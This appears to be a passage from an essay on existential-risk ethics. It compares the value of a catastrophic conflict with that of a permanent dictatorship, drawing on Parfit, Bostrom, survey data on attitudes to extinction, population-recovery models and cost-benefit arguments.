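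*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) applies similar reasoning to delay. Bostrom estimates that our region of the universe could support at least 10<sup>23</sup> people, so each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion possible lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of the total, while extinction loses all of it. For someone who wants as much well-being as possible, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

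By that standard, how long survivors would take to rebuild hardly matters. If the future could last a billion years, even a delay of 33,000 years, Rodriguez's slowest case, would only be as bad as adding 0.0033 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Whether people survive and rebuild, and what kind of society results, matters far more. The argument does not favour disorder over dictatorship, however, because a permanent worldwide dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts this reasoning still needs values for *e*, *r*, *q*, *u* and *d*.

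Parfit's comparison also assumes that the population would eventually recover. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test that assumption with three models of how many children people have:

- In the Malthusian model, food and other natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, so numbers rise again until they reach the old limit.
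- If custom determines family size, survivors may go on having as many children as before, and the population may never return to its old level.
- In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh the costs and benefits of children. Fewer workers means higher wages, which makes time spent raising children more expensive. With Alexandrie and Eden's numbers, the permanent fall in population can be proportionally larger than the original disaster.

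A disaster that destroys people and productive resources in equal proportion could also have permanent effects. If a war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of its land, machines and buildings, each survivor would have as much to work with as before and no economic reason to have a larger family. The population could then stay at half its former size. If the value of the future depends on how many people live in it, *q* could be no higher than 0.5, which is low enough to make dictatorship the better option in the example above.

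That conclusion requires the causes of family size to stay much the same for an extremely long time, as Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge. Customs about family size have changed greatly within a single century, so they seem very unlikely to keep the population smaller for a million years. But the population could stay smaller for long enough to affect the next attempt at advanced AI, and the models are a good reason not to assume that mass death would be harmless in the long run.

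### What people say about extinction

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with 2,507 people from the British and American public and the University of Oxford's students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. They also left out the word "nuclear" and replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", so that those words would not influence the answers.

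Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Those who chose the second found extinction "uniquely bad".

Other groups saw different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third group was reminded that humanity could recover from the deaths of 80 per cent of people and might have a long future. A fourth was told that, unless everyone died, humanity would recover and enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

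| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Each figure is the share of people giving the usual ranking who found extinction uniquely bad. Every result differed statistically significantly from that for the basic question, except the American result for sterility. Among 71 people whose chief cause was reducing existential risk, the equivalent figures were 86 per cent for the basic question and 95 per cent for the wonderful future.

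Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and forget the long-term consequences. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which may mean more people would agree with Parfit after careful thought. The effect of the reminder is weaker evidence, because participants were told which consideration to think about. Even with the reminder, half of the British group and most of the American group did not find extinction uniquely bad.

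The large majorities in the last row also depended on participants being told that recovery was certain and that an excellent future would follow, which amounts to setting *r* and *q* at 1. Nobody can promise that about a real war. The survey also did not mention dictatorship or ask whether anyone should risk a war. Someone who believes that extinction is far worse than a war with survivors may still refuse to risk either.

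### The claims of people alive now

Counting possible future people equally with living ones is controversial. On a person-affecting view, actions are good or bad because of what they do to particular people, and never existing harms nobody. Bostrom considers a version of this view in which we have duties mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from settling space, the main harm of sudden extinction is that everyone loses perhaps 40 years of life. He thinks preventing extinction would then be very important but would no longer outweigh everything else.

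On this view, contrary to Parfit's, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would be almost as bad as extinction. Today's eight billion people would lose about 320 billion years of life if all of them died and about 317 billion if 99 per cent did, so the last 80 million deaths would add only 1 per cent to the loss. A nuclear war that killed 6 billion would be about three quarters as bad as extinction, even if the survivors rebuilt everything.

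In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to letting a small group of scholars decide how much future lives should count. They argue that much research on existential risk relies on an uncommon combination of beliefs, including that it is good to create as many happy lives as possible and that humans should develop into something greater. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured judging actions by their consequences, and the whole combination is presumably rarer still. They admit that an unpopular view may be correct. But since nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, they want many more people to help decide which risks are worth taking.

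Many of the people put at risk would not have consented. In a discussion of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, *Gain-of-Function Research* treats freedom from serious risks that one has not agreed to as a good in itself, which may conflict with the general welfare. A few governments could decide to risk a disorderly conflict, but the hunger after a nuclear war would reach people in countries that had no part in the decision. Good odds would not give those governments the right to impose the risk on others. Dictatorship would be worse in this respect, because people who had not agreed to it would also be unable to withdraw. The lack of consent therefore counts most strongly against taking either risk when a government could reduce both.

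Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the enormous number of possible future lives, because that reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for a tiny reduction in existential risk. Most voters would not accept such a policy, because they care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist.

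They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and argue that it already justifies spending much more on prevention. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion. Using Ord's estimates, they put the risk of one over the next century at 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. If these risks are independent, they combine to about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade. An average American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe during the next decade is therefore about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

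The same method gives the added risk that citizens would bear under a policy of tolerating disorder. If the policy raised the chance of such a catastrophe by 2 percentage points in a decade, each person's risk of death would rise by about 1.1 points, more than doubling. A government would have to persuade voters that avoiding dictatorship was worth the added risk to them. It might succeed, because people value their own freedom and many have risked death for it.

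Cost-benefit analysis also leaves out deaths abroad if each government considers only its own citizens, so a country that expected to suffer little from a war could approve a policy that starved people elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley would also let governments pay for things that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges to help civilization recover, if advocates can persuade citizens to support them. Refuges would raise *r* at modest cost without requiring anyone to accept a greater risk of war.

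### How moral views change the ranking

One way to combine these concerns is to divide the moral weight between people alive now and humanity's later prospects. Suppose a conflict kills three quarters of the people alive and the survivors live as well as before. The present generation then keeps 0.25 of what it had to look forward to. Suppose that under a dictatorship, by contrast, everyone survives but their lives are worth 0.6 of what they would have been. For the later prospects, the table uses the earlier values of 0.68 for the conflict and 0.44 for the dictatorship.

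| Weight on people alive now | Value of conflict | Value of dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The ranking reverses when people alive now receive more than about 41 per cent of the weight. If *e* is 0.3, about 15 per cent is enough. The choice therefore depends on both the moral question and the factual ones, and someone who cares only a little about the deaths in themselves may still reject disorder if the risk of extinction is high.

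People who count every life equally, whenever it is lived, give the present generation almost no extra weight. Eight billion lives are less than a millionth of 10<sup>16</sup> lives, so the deaths are a terrible loss but hardly affect the ranking. People who hold a strict person-affecting view give the present generation nearly all the weight, so the deaths decide the ranking unless life under the dictator would be worth less than a quarter as much as a free life.

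Discounting the future has a similar effect. If well-being counts for 1 per cent less with each year that passes, the next hundred years carry about 63 per cent of the weight of the entire future. Survivors would spend much or all of that century in hardship, and a free society that returned after a thousand years would count for almost nothing. Economists have good reasons to discount future money, since people will probably be richer, but it is much harder to justify giving a person's suffering less weight because it happens later.

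Some moral views cannot be expressed as weights. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill innocent people for the sake of a better future would refuse to start a war against a would-be dictator, whatever the result of the formula. The same person might allow AI to spread, because they would hold those who began any later war responsible for it. People have long disagreed about how much blame a government shares for a war that it foresaw and could have prevented, and better estimates of *e* or *q* would not settle that question.

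The ranking also depends on the number of deaths. If a conflict killed 10 per cent of people and left the rest as well off as before, the present generation would keep 0.9 of its prospects, compared with 0.6 under the dictatorship. Conflict would then rank above dictatorship at every weight in the table. But people choosing between the two dangers could not know in advance how many people the conflict would kill.
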